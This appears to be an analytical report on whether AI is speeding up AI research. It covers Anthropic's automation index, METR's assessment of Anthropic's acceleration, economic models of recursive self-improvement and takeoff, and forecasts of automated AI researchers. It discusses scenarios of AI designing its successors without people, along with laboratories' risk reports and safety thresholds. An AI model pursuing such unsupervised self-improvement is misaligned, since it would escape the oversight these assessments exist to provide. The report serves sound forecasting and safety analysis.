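Here Y is a researcher's output, C is the amount of code and R is the amount of all other work, each relative to the earlier period. The exponent s is the share of working time that coding used to take. If C is 8 and R stays at 1, a researcher who used to spend half the week coding now produces 2.8 times as much, one who spent a third produces 2 times as much, and one who spent a fifth produces 1.5 times as much. In this model, Kwa's conclusion holds only if coding used to take at least a third of researchers' time.

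It also needs the new code to be as useful as the old. If half of the new code is padding, C is 4, and the factor for someone who used to code half the week falls from 2.8 to 2. One reader who commented on Kwa's post described this problem at their own company, which can now try out more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before.

Another reader assumed that other work is a strict bottleneck, so that each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thinking. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could then only double the amount of code. Under this assumption, an eightfold rise is possible only if coding took at least seven-eighths of the time. Otherwise, either researchers found ways to use code in place of other work, as Kwa's argument allows, or much of the new code does little for research, and the volume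 of code isn't enough to tell which.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index grades research work by how automated it is. AI led 26% of the work (automation level 4) in August 2026, up from about 1% in February. Anthropic's own models assigned the grades, so a bias in the models could affect the result. A constant bias would affect the trend less, but newer models might also grade more generously than older ones.

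Even with perfect grading, the agents' share could rise without AI taking over any work that people used to do. Suppose people direct 100 pieces of work, and agents then lead 35 more that nobody would have done before. The agents' share is now 26% (35 of 135). If the extra pieces are small experiments of little value, the laboratory's research hardly speeds up.

Benjamin Todd, whom TheZvi quotes, projects from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research in mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Different curves through the same two data points give very different dates. A straight line from 1% to 26% passes 50% in February 2027 and reaches 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve passes 50% in October 2026 and 90% in early 2027. Both projections are also for level 4, which still needs human supervision.

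Delegated work makes a laboratory's models improve faster only if the agent does the task correctly, the result is useful, and the result doesn't then wait weeks for a reviewer or for chips. OpenAI's success rates are evidence about whether agents do tasks correctly, and Anthropic's trouble with code review is evidence about delays. None of the records so far tracks a delegated task through to a better model.

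### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster, and then how much of any change was due to AI. This approach avoids adding up tasks of unknown value, but it makes the cause harder to establish.

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's list, reproduced by TheZvi, it could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, including sample tasks and graded answers, and historical data on how efficiently Anthropic trains its models. It also saw figures for staffing, training compute, code and spending on AI agents, along with surveys and internal documents on research that AI had done by itself. METR interviewed about 15 important staff members, though the most sensitive topics were off limits. Two Anthropic researchers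 met METR often, collected data and did some of the analysis.

METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is that AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before.

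Because the interval starts at 1.5, chance alone is unlikely to have produced the acceleration on this index. The interval does not account for the choice of index, models or starting date, and those choices matter more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories.

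An earlier calculation shows how much the starting date can affect the result. In April, Anthropic compared its rate of progress before and after a chosen model. Progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it came with the next major model, Opus 4.6. Both results relied heavily on Mythos Preview, which had just scored far above the old trend. METR's estimate is less dependent on that one jump because it draws on several later models.

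The figure of 1.4 has two plausible explanations. Anthropic may have caught up with its rivals and then overtaken them, which would raise its own rate much more than the industry's. Or other laboratories may also have sped up, but in models they have not released. OpenAI's internal index gives some support to the first explanation, because its rate of 16.4 points a year is only a little above the public rate. In April, Anthropic put its own earlier rate at about 15.5 points a year, and 1.9 times that is about 29. The two internal indices may not use the same scale, but OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents, and its index shows nothing like a doubling.

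METR gives reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The index consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. The baseline may also be too low, which would inflate the ratio. Infobae reports METR's concern that growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, and Chan and Huamani mention in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. In the other direction, progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks.

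### What the unreleased models add

Anthropic finished training three unreleased models while METR was preparing or doing its assessment. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, training ended in July for the model codenamed Model 2, between August and September for Model 3, and between September and October for Model 4. METR also had data on an unreleased model from 2022.

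Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is 1.9 because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Those models continue the faster trend, which counts against reading the public scores as a single jump at Mythos. A single jump would fit a plateau or steady growth as easily as a takeoff, but several models in a row above the old trend are stronger evidence of a sustained acceleration.

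Public scores normally lag behind internal ones. If scores rise 29 points a year and a model is released four months after its training ends, the public index is almost ten points behind the laboratory. If that delay stays the same, outsiders see the true rate of progress, only later. But if laboratories hold models back for longer, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, the public trend can flatten while internal progress continues. An analyst can also mistake steady progress for acceleration by dating older models by their release and the newest by the end of their training. With a four-month delay, the analyst would count 16 months of progress as 12, and progress would look 1.33 times as fast as before.

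Kinniment and colleagues evaluated only public models for METR's November time horizons, so their estimates leave out any models Anthropic had trained by October but not yet released. The steady rise of 14 points a year on the public ECI likewise does not rule out a recent acceleration inside one company. Once Anthropic releases these models, independent testers can check METR's account by seeing whether the models' scores are as far above the old trend as METR's estimate implies.

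### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This weakens one of the explanations Todd had favoured for the jump in early 2026. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested to him that the model was about five times larger, and he expected a gain from increased size to be temporary. He doubted that AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to start a feedback loop, though he could not rule it out.

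METR's best guess, with a lot of uncertainty, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplied that pace by about 1.7. AI's multiplier would be 1.2 if the overall pace were 1.3 times what it was before, and 2.1 if it had tripled.

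Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, so the 80% remains a judgement. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant and seldom through fully autonomous work. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that many of METR's conclusions match his own. In his summary, one of them is that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. So if the pace really has doubled, it has done so well before research-level automation.

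Staff give much higher estimates of their own gains. In informal company polls on Slack, users of the most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

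The number is also hard to reconcile with a normal working week. Even if AI did everything else instantly, a researcher could produce 12 times as much only if the work that still needs a person used to take at most 3 hours and 20 minutes of a 40-hour week. OpenAI's researchers, at least, still intervene in most of their longer successful tasks. Some of Anthropic's staff may be thinking of the jobs where AI helps most, or counting work they would never have attempted without it.

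More careful surveys produce smaller estimates. METR asked AI users how much AI changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. Their answers were mostly consistent with one another, but people can be consistently wrong about their own productivity.

Even the direction of the self-reports only slightly supports METR's conclusion. Anthropic's staff reported that their productivity tripled between March and October, from about four times to 12 times. If the company's progress were even roughly proportional to those numbers, its pace should have changed far more than METR's estimate allows.

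### Whether anything is about to hold progress back

METR distinguished compute for training from compute for experiments when it tentatively found that nothing would seriously hold up progress for 12 months. The distinction matters because the chips to run experiments become more valuable as agents make experiments easier to design and code. OpenAI similarly writes that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time, and that compute may become a more important limit as other obstacles shrink.

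The finding is better evidence against a plateau in 2027 than for a takeoff, because a company can keep improving its models at twice its old rate without speeding up any further. METR sees a significant risk of faster acceleration because it found no strong diminishing returns, but it also warns that it may be missing important bottlenecks. TheZvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without people, less than a year away. But METR's headline result compares one rate before October 2025 with one rate after it, so it shows a single change of pace, after which progress could follow many different curves.

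The result surprised people who had thought carefully about the question. TheZvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR's researchers expected little acceleration, their conclusion is less likely to reflect what they hoped or feared to find.

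### How far outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says that much of the withheld evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

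Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. But it depended on Anthropic for the data and much of the explanation, and Anthropic turned down a few of its requests. Some of METR's team disagreed about the findings.

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is plausible if the redacted pages describe which methods produced the gains. It applies less clearly to the missing analysis of bottlenecks, which would help outsiders judge how long the acceleration can last. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Some investors might welcome news of rapid progress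 and others might worry about the risks, so it is hard to say which way the planned sale would have biased the company.

In May, an outside review by METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. The staff survey behind it was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it, which METR now believes is happening.

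The next disagreement was about timing. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but, in its view, not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, went further. Based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, she thinks the company has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

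The two estimates may be closer than they look. Anthropic was describing its research in the summer, and METR the progress of Anthropic's models in October, after at least two more had finished training. METR estimates that even then AI had multiplied the pace by only about 1.7, which also falls short of doubling.

OpenAI's research has had no comparable outside assessment, so the only account of it is the company's own. Toner and colleagues found in January that public knowledge of research automation depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release. METR's work adds outside evidence, but only for one company and one period. McCandlish promised in early November that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its own speed within weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy.

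## Economic models of AI that improves AI

Economists have modeled takeoff with a short equation. In it, progress keeps accelerating after AI research is fully automated only if AI adds research effort faster than improvements become harder to find. Published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold, and most have error ranges that include it, so takeoff remains an open possibility. The same models give little support to a plateau before AI can do the research, because even in the pessimistic ones, progress slows after AI has taken it over.

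### The feedback loop as an equation

Let S be the quality of a laboratory's AI software, meaning how much useful work the laboratory gets from a fixed number of chips. In the simplest version of the model, S grows at the rate

g = c · E^λ · S^(−β)

Here E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by about 30% unless effort rises.

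While people do the research, E grows only as fast as the laboratory can hire. Once AI does all of it, E grows in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting S in place of E gives

g = c′ · S^(λ − β)

where c′ is another constant. The growth rate now rises with S if λ is larger than β and falls if it is smaller. Since r = λ/β, the dividing line is r = 1.

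The table shows one invented case on each side of the line. In every column, the first doubling of software quality after automation takes six months.

| | r = 1.5 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.4) | r = 1 (λ = β) | r = 0.67 (λ = 0.4, β = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Sixth doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 1.5 months | 6 months | 24 months |
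| First ten doublings together | 2.9 years | 5 years | 10 years |

Even in the right-hand column, software becomes about 1,000 times better in ten years. That column also leaves out the jump in research effort when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that AI running on OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They divide the ten trillion tokens the chips can generate each day by the 500,000 a model uses to do one day of a human researcher's work. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

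Suppose that effort rises only 1,000-fold. With λ at 0.4, progress immediately becomes about 16 times as fast. It then slows with every doubling, but software improves a million-fold before the pace is back to where it started. This takes a little over three years, compared with ten at the old pace. (The equation has no ceiling, so it allows improvements that may be physically impossible.)

If r is below 1, the acceleration therefore fades. But r describes what happens once AI supplies the research effort, and a plateau as defined here would set in before that. Someone who believes r is below 1 has a good argument against takeoff but still needs a separate reason to expect progress to stop before AI can automate research.

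### What past progress implies for r

Researchers estimate r from periods of steady growth. For g to stay constant, the gain from extra effort must exactly cancel the rising difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of E must equal β times the growth rate of S. It follows that

r = growth rate of S / growth rate of E

r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that both roughly triple each year, which makes r about 1.

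*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a new estimate and lists earlier ones. Two of the earlier estimates come from Forethought. Eth and Davidson (2025) compared progress in several areas of software with the growth in research inputs, and Davidson and Houlden (2025) looked at computer vision. Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied computer chess. Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied several areas of AI research, and Chan and colleagues rely on their results.

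| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | – | 1–4 | Several areas of software |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | – | Language models |
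| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Cost of running AI models |

Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models is the only central estimate of r whose range lies wholly above 1. It covers the right field, but it comes from years when computing power also grew very fast. Some of the gain attributed to research may have come from the extra chips. If so, r would be lower in a loop with a fixed number of chips. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting authors on published papers, which could make the estimate too high or too low.

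Chan and colleagues give reasons why r could be higher. Most estimates cover only pretraining, which leaves out later stages of training and better software around the model. They also equate a more capable system with a larger number of researchers. If one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones could, gains in capability add more research effort than the estimates include.

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how fast a takeoff could be. λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01 across three fields, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to halve the computing power needed for training. Progress would reach ten times today's pace about 17 months after full automation.

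The 17-month figure depends on a generous value of λ. Naam points out that a λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Tadepalli assumes that λ cannot exceed 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If r stays at Chan and colleagues' average of about 1.39, the same calculation gives 23 months when λ is 1 and 44 months when λ is 0.5. So r determines whether progress keeps accelerating, while λ strongly affects how soon anyone would notice. The ratio of past growth rates is evidence about r but not about λ.

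Garicano and Imas find that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last. Any β above zero would produce this effect, so the models already include it. Rising costs would count against takeoff only if they rose faster than AI could add research effort.

### How strong the loop is today

The equation for r starts from full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask a question that bears on the present: are AI systems already useful enough in research for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips? In their model, this depends on the product of three quantities:

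(r) × (research effort added per ECI point) × (ECI points added by better algorithms) > 1

The estimate for r is 1. The last quantity comes from the relationship between training compute and ECI scores, in which doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. That gain must then at least double the laboratory's research effort. Each point, roughly the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, must therefore raise research effort by about 15%.

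Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to that threshold by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and brought researchers little or no measurable gain. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, so the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. The gain in staff productivity also overstates the gain in research effort, because part of that effort is chips for experiments. Even the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October 2026 would hardly change the conclusion, because reaching the threshold over 16 points would take a gain of almost exactly that size, and the model the staff were using was probably more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

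Naam is more pessimistic. He calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right, each ECI point would add only 1.5% to 3% to research effort in Cunningham and colleagues' terms.

METR's assessment of Anthropic allows a rough check that does not depend on staff estimates of their own productivity. Its figures imply that by October 2026, AI had multiplied Anthropic's pace of progress by about 1.7. Over the preceding year, the best models gained about 14 points on the public index and perhaps 29 on Anthropic's own. If the pace of progress is proportional to research effort, each point added 2% to 4% to that effort.

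| Basis | Research effort added per ECI point | Share of what the loop needs |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 15% | 100% |
| Staff's estimate of a fourfold gain | 9% | 60% |
| METR's figures, converted | 2–4% | 12–25% |
| Naam's calculation, converted | 1.5–3% | 10–20% |

All three estimates are below the threshold, and the two lower ones largely agree. But the estimates are averages over a year or more, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. A model that can run an experiment by itself is worth far more to a laboratory than one that completes lines of code, even if the difference in points between them is the same as between two earlier models.

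The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, r doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the staff's estimate would exceed. But a tenfold rate is hard to reconcile with the ECI scores. Combined with the recent growth in training compute, it would have raised the best score by about 23 points a year. The best score actually rose by 14 points a year, closer to the 16 or so that a threefold rate would give.

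### Tasks that resist automation

Tadepalli's model allows for tasks that only people can do. He objects to the usual equation because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his version, research consists of many tasks that all have to get done. AI can do a share α of them, and people do the rest. However much computing power the AI has, research output cannot exceed

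L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is what the human researchers could produce without AI, and σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. If every project needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, σ is zero. A laboratory that has automated 90% of its tasks could then produce at most ten times as much as before. If σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 370 times as much. Nobody has measured σ for tasks in AI research. Tadepalli takes his value from GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation.

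In this model, a software-driven takeoff requires both capability and efficiency to rise fast enough. Capability, the share of tasks AI can do, must rise fast enough that the tasks left to humans do not hold back the rest. Efficiency is the work AI gets from each chip, and unless it rises too, automating more tasks only spreads the same AI effort more thinly. Each condition has its own version of r, which must exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency.

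Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that 49% is not the probability of a takeoff, since it depends on how he chose the ranges. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. A takeoff occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

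The capability estimate is less reliable than it looks. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizons by assuming that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. On that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. But a short task can still be hard to automate. A senior researcher may need only an afternoon to decide which of two projects gets the chips, and AI models have so far been weakest at judgements of that kind.

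With Tadepalli's central values for the other parameters, the capability condition holds as long as the relevant horizon doubles at least every 15 months. The horizons METR measures have doubled more than three times as fast as that. But in Naam's reading of OpenAI's records of real research tasks, the horizon barely moved between January and July 2026. If that reading is right and the trend continues, the condition would fail by a wide margin.

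Automating only some kinds of research can also produce a short burst of progress, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model consists of two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves. Progress can also stop at a ceiling, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Because AI helps most with work that is easy to check, an early acceleration could end before it reaches the harder parts of research.

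Tadepalli's model never reaches full automation, so it does not cover what would happen if AI took over the last human tasks. It also represents superhuman judgement only as higher efficiency on a task that AI can already do. AI with much better research judgement than any person could therefore speed up progress by more than the model allows.

### Experiments that need more computing power

Computing power for experiments may limit AI progress more than research staff does. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Diverting the final training runs' share to experiments would have increased the computing power for experiments by only 11%.

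The effect on the loop depends on how large experiments have to be. If researchers can keep testing ideas on small models, better software means each test takes less compute, so a laboratory can run more tests as well as more AI researchers. If a useful test always needs, say, a thousandth of the compute used in the largest training run, better software makes both more efficient together, and the laboratory's chips support the same number of tests as before, however many AI researchers it runs.

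Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that about a third of the cost of developing a model went to researchers' pay. If a laboratory divides its money sensibly, this suggests that a 1% increase in researchers adds about a third of a percent to research effort. If the number of experiments is fixed, r would then have to exceed 3 for progress to keep accelerating, and no central estimate in the table above is that high. If every idea also needs a fixed number of tests, progress would not keep accelerating at any value of r.

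Chan and colleagues report that a software-driven takeoff is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but they consider the evidence mixed on whether experiments do need it. More capable AI could choose its experiments better or learn more from each. Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute, but their results were inconclusive.

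Some algorithms create a harder limit because they work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability is

C = min(A, T) · T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability until A equals T. After that they add nothing until the laboratory gets more chips, so capability stops at T². Unlike an r below 1, this could produce a complete standstill, although it would probably come after AI had learned to do the research.

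Cunningham and colleagues also model economic loops, in which revenue from better models buys more chips and data. If the software loop had 60% of the necessary strength, the economic loops would need to supply only the other 40%. They have not yet estimated the strength of the economic loops, which they expect to be slower than the software loop. A takeoff that relied on the economic loops could not happen until new data centres were built.

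### Limits on parallel work

A laboratory with millions of AI researchers also has to find useful work for all of them. The standard models assume that adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. No number of engineers will double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to identify a change, make it and test it before anyone can build on the result.

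Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, extends the model to include the technology for dividing and coordinating research. This technology limits how many researchers can work productively at once. If it improves as fast as the research workforce grows, r still determines the outcome. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI technology as a whole, a takeoff still happens but takes longer. If it improves even more slowly, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

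AI systems that do research can share code, experiment logs and everything they have learned without the years of training people need. Trammell therefore expects coordination to improve greatly when AI replaces people, though this may happen only once. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

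Naam thinks the limit is already visible. In the experiments he reviews, larger teams of agents get through many separate problems faster, but their gains on harder problems often shrink quickly and sometimes stop. He finds that each tenfold increase in the number of agents adds at best about as much as the previous one, and often less. If this pattern holds, λ in the growth equation would fall towards zero as the workforce grows. If ideas also keep getting harder to find, r would eventually drop below 1, whatever its value today.

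OpenAI's records seem to show something similar. Naam reports that the company's token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments would take more than 1,000 times as many tokens. But agents do much besides starting experiments, and the supply of chips limits how many experiments can run, so the ratio is weak evidence of how well agents work together.

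OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once to solve a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. This may not be a counterexample, because fewer agents, perhaps 100, might have solved it in the same time.

Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt that copying today's models would be enough for a takeoff, but it is weaker evidence about a loop in which the models also improve. The software that coordinates agents is also new, and tests of existing teams of agents don't show how fast it can improve, which is Trammell's question.

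### Long training runs

The feedback loop also has to wait for training runs, the largest of which can take three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines what such delays do to the mathematics. (He uses r for 1 + λ − β instead of λ/β. Both versions have their dividing line at 1, but their values generally differ.)

In the usual equation, improvements feed back into research continuously. With r at 1.5, the doubling times in the first table of this section shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years. Nobody expects infinite progress, but the result affects how abrupt a takeoff looks in the model. Ord points out that a real laboratory improves in steps, because it must build one AI system before that system can help build the next. He calls the length of each step the generation time. Software quality can become infinite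 by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

Ord borrows an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Each generation of computers is twice as fast as the last, and AI researchers running on them need half as long to design the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. But if no generation can take less than three months, the first four doublings take 45 months. After that, computer speed keeps doubling every three months, a 16-fold increase each year, but the doublings no longer come any faster.

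Takeoff is possible even if each generation of AI takes some minimum time to develop, because each generation can bring a bigger improvement than the last. In one of Ord's examples, a system with ability A produces a successor with ability A + A². Starting from 2, ability rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and growth keeps accelerating even if every step takes three months. But if each generation brings the same proportional gain, long training runs keep growth from accelerating, leaving it fast but steady.

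Laboratories may be able to avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or by training more efficiently so that a model reaches a given level of ability sooner. Chan and colleagues mention both approaches but find no direct evidence on how much either can help.

### The missing measurements

Much of the disagreement between these models comes down to five quantities that nobody has measured well.

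| Quantity | Why it matters | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in the efficiency of leading models | Sets the numerator of r | Laboratories publish the compute behind models released since 2024 |
| Research effort added by a more capable model | Determines the loop's strength before full automation | A randomised trial in which some researchers use a better model |
| Compute needed for a useful experiment as models grow | Decides whether experiments would hold back AI researchers | Give teams different amounts of labour and compute |
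| How easily progress on one research task makes up for a lack of progress on another | Determines how much the last human tasks slow everything else | Track which tasks delay projects as AI takes over others |
| Progress from additional AI agents working at the same time | Determines λ for a very large AI workforce | Give teams of different sizes the same research problem |

In Tadepalli's simulations, the efficiency of leading models has the most influence on whether a takeoff occurs. Knowing this efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about that outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

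Some of the measurements would be cheap. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model faster, and seeing when extra agents start to repeat each other's work. Running all the groups for the same length of time would help show how much of any slowdown comes from limits on teamwork and how much from the problem getting harder.

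Only the laboratories can supply some of the other numbers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but without the current figure, outsiders cannot tell whether AI coding now uses a small part of that compute or most of it.

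## Forecasts on record and how earlier ones fared

Since early 2025, forecasters have often underestimated how well AI would score on tests but expected it to take over whole jobs sooner than it has. Automating AI research depends on both kinds of progress, and current forecasts of when it will happen vary widely.

### What each side has committed to

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki described the dates as internal goals and said "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". OpenAI gave no probability, so a missed date would be only weak evidence against its view of AI progress.

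In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that a leading model can train its own successor without people at 30% for 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028. He doesn't expect it sooner because he thinks research needs some creativity, which AI has yet to show in a major way. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he will conclude that current technology has a fundamental deficiency that only human invention can overcome.

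Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. By their definition, this is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the world's best human researchers and no AI. TheZvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of reaching it in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%".

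Taylor Lunt, a programmer, is one of the few sceptics to have published predictions that others can score. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, he expects that at the end of 2027 AI will not have fully automated AI research, will not outperform most AI researchers or programmers, and will not be meaningfully improving itself. He also predicts broad agreement that language models are reaching a plateau.

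Surveys and forecasting sites usually cover general AI rather than AI that can do a leading laboratory's research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). AI Impacts' median is 2042. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, showed October 2032 on its question list in July 2026. In late November, Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his estimated probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

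| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | Condition | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI", beyond Nobel laureates in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None | March 2025 |
| Lunt | AI research not fully automated | Still true at the end of 2027 | None | 2025 |
| Redwood Research (Ryan Greenblatt) | Anthropic's "powerful AI" | 6% by early 2027 | None | Late 2025 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher, under human supervision | March 2028 | A goal, with no probability | Late 2025 |
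| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | It happens before 2100 | Spring 2026 |
| Clark | A leading model can train its successor without people | 30% for 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | None | May 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | None | July 2026 |
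| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
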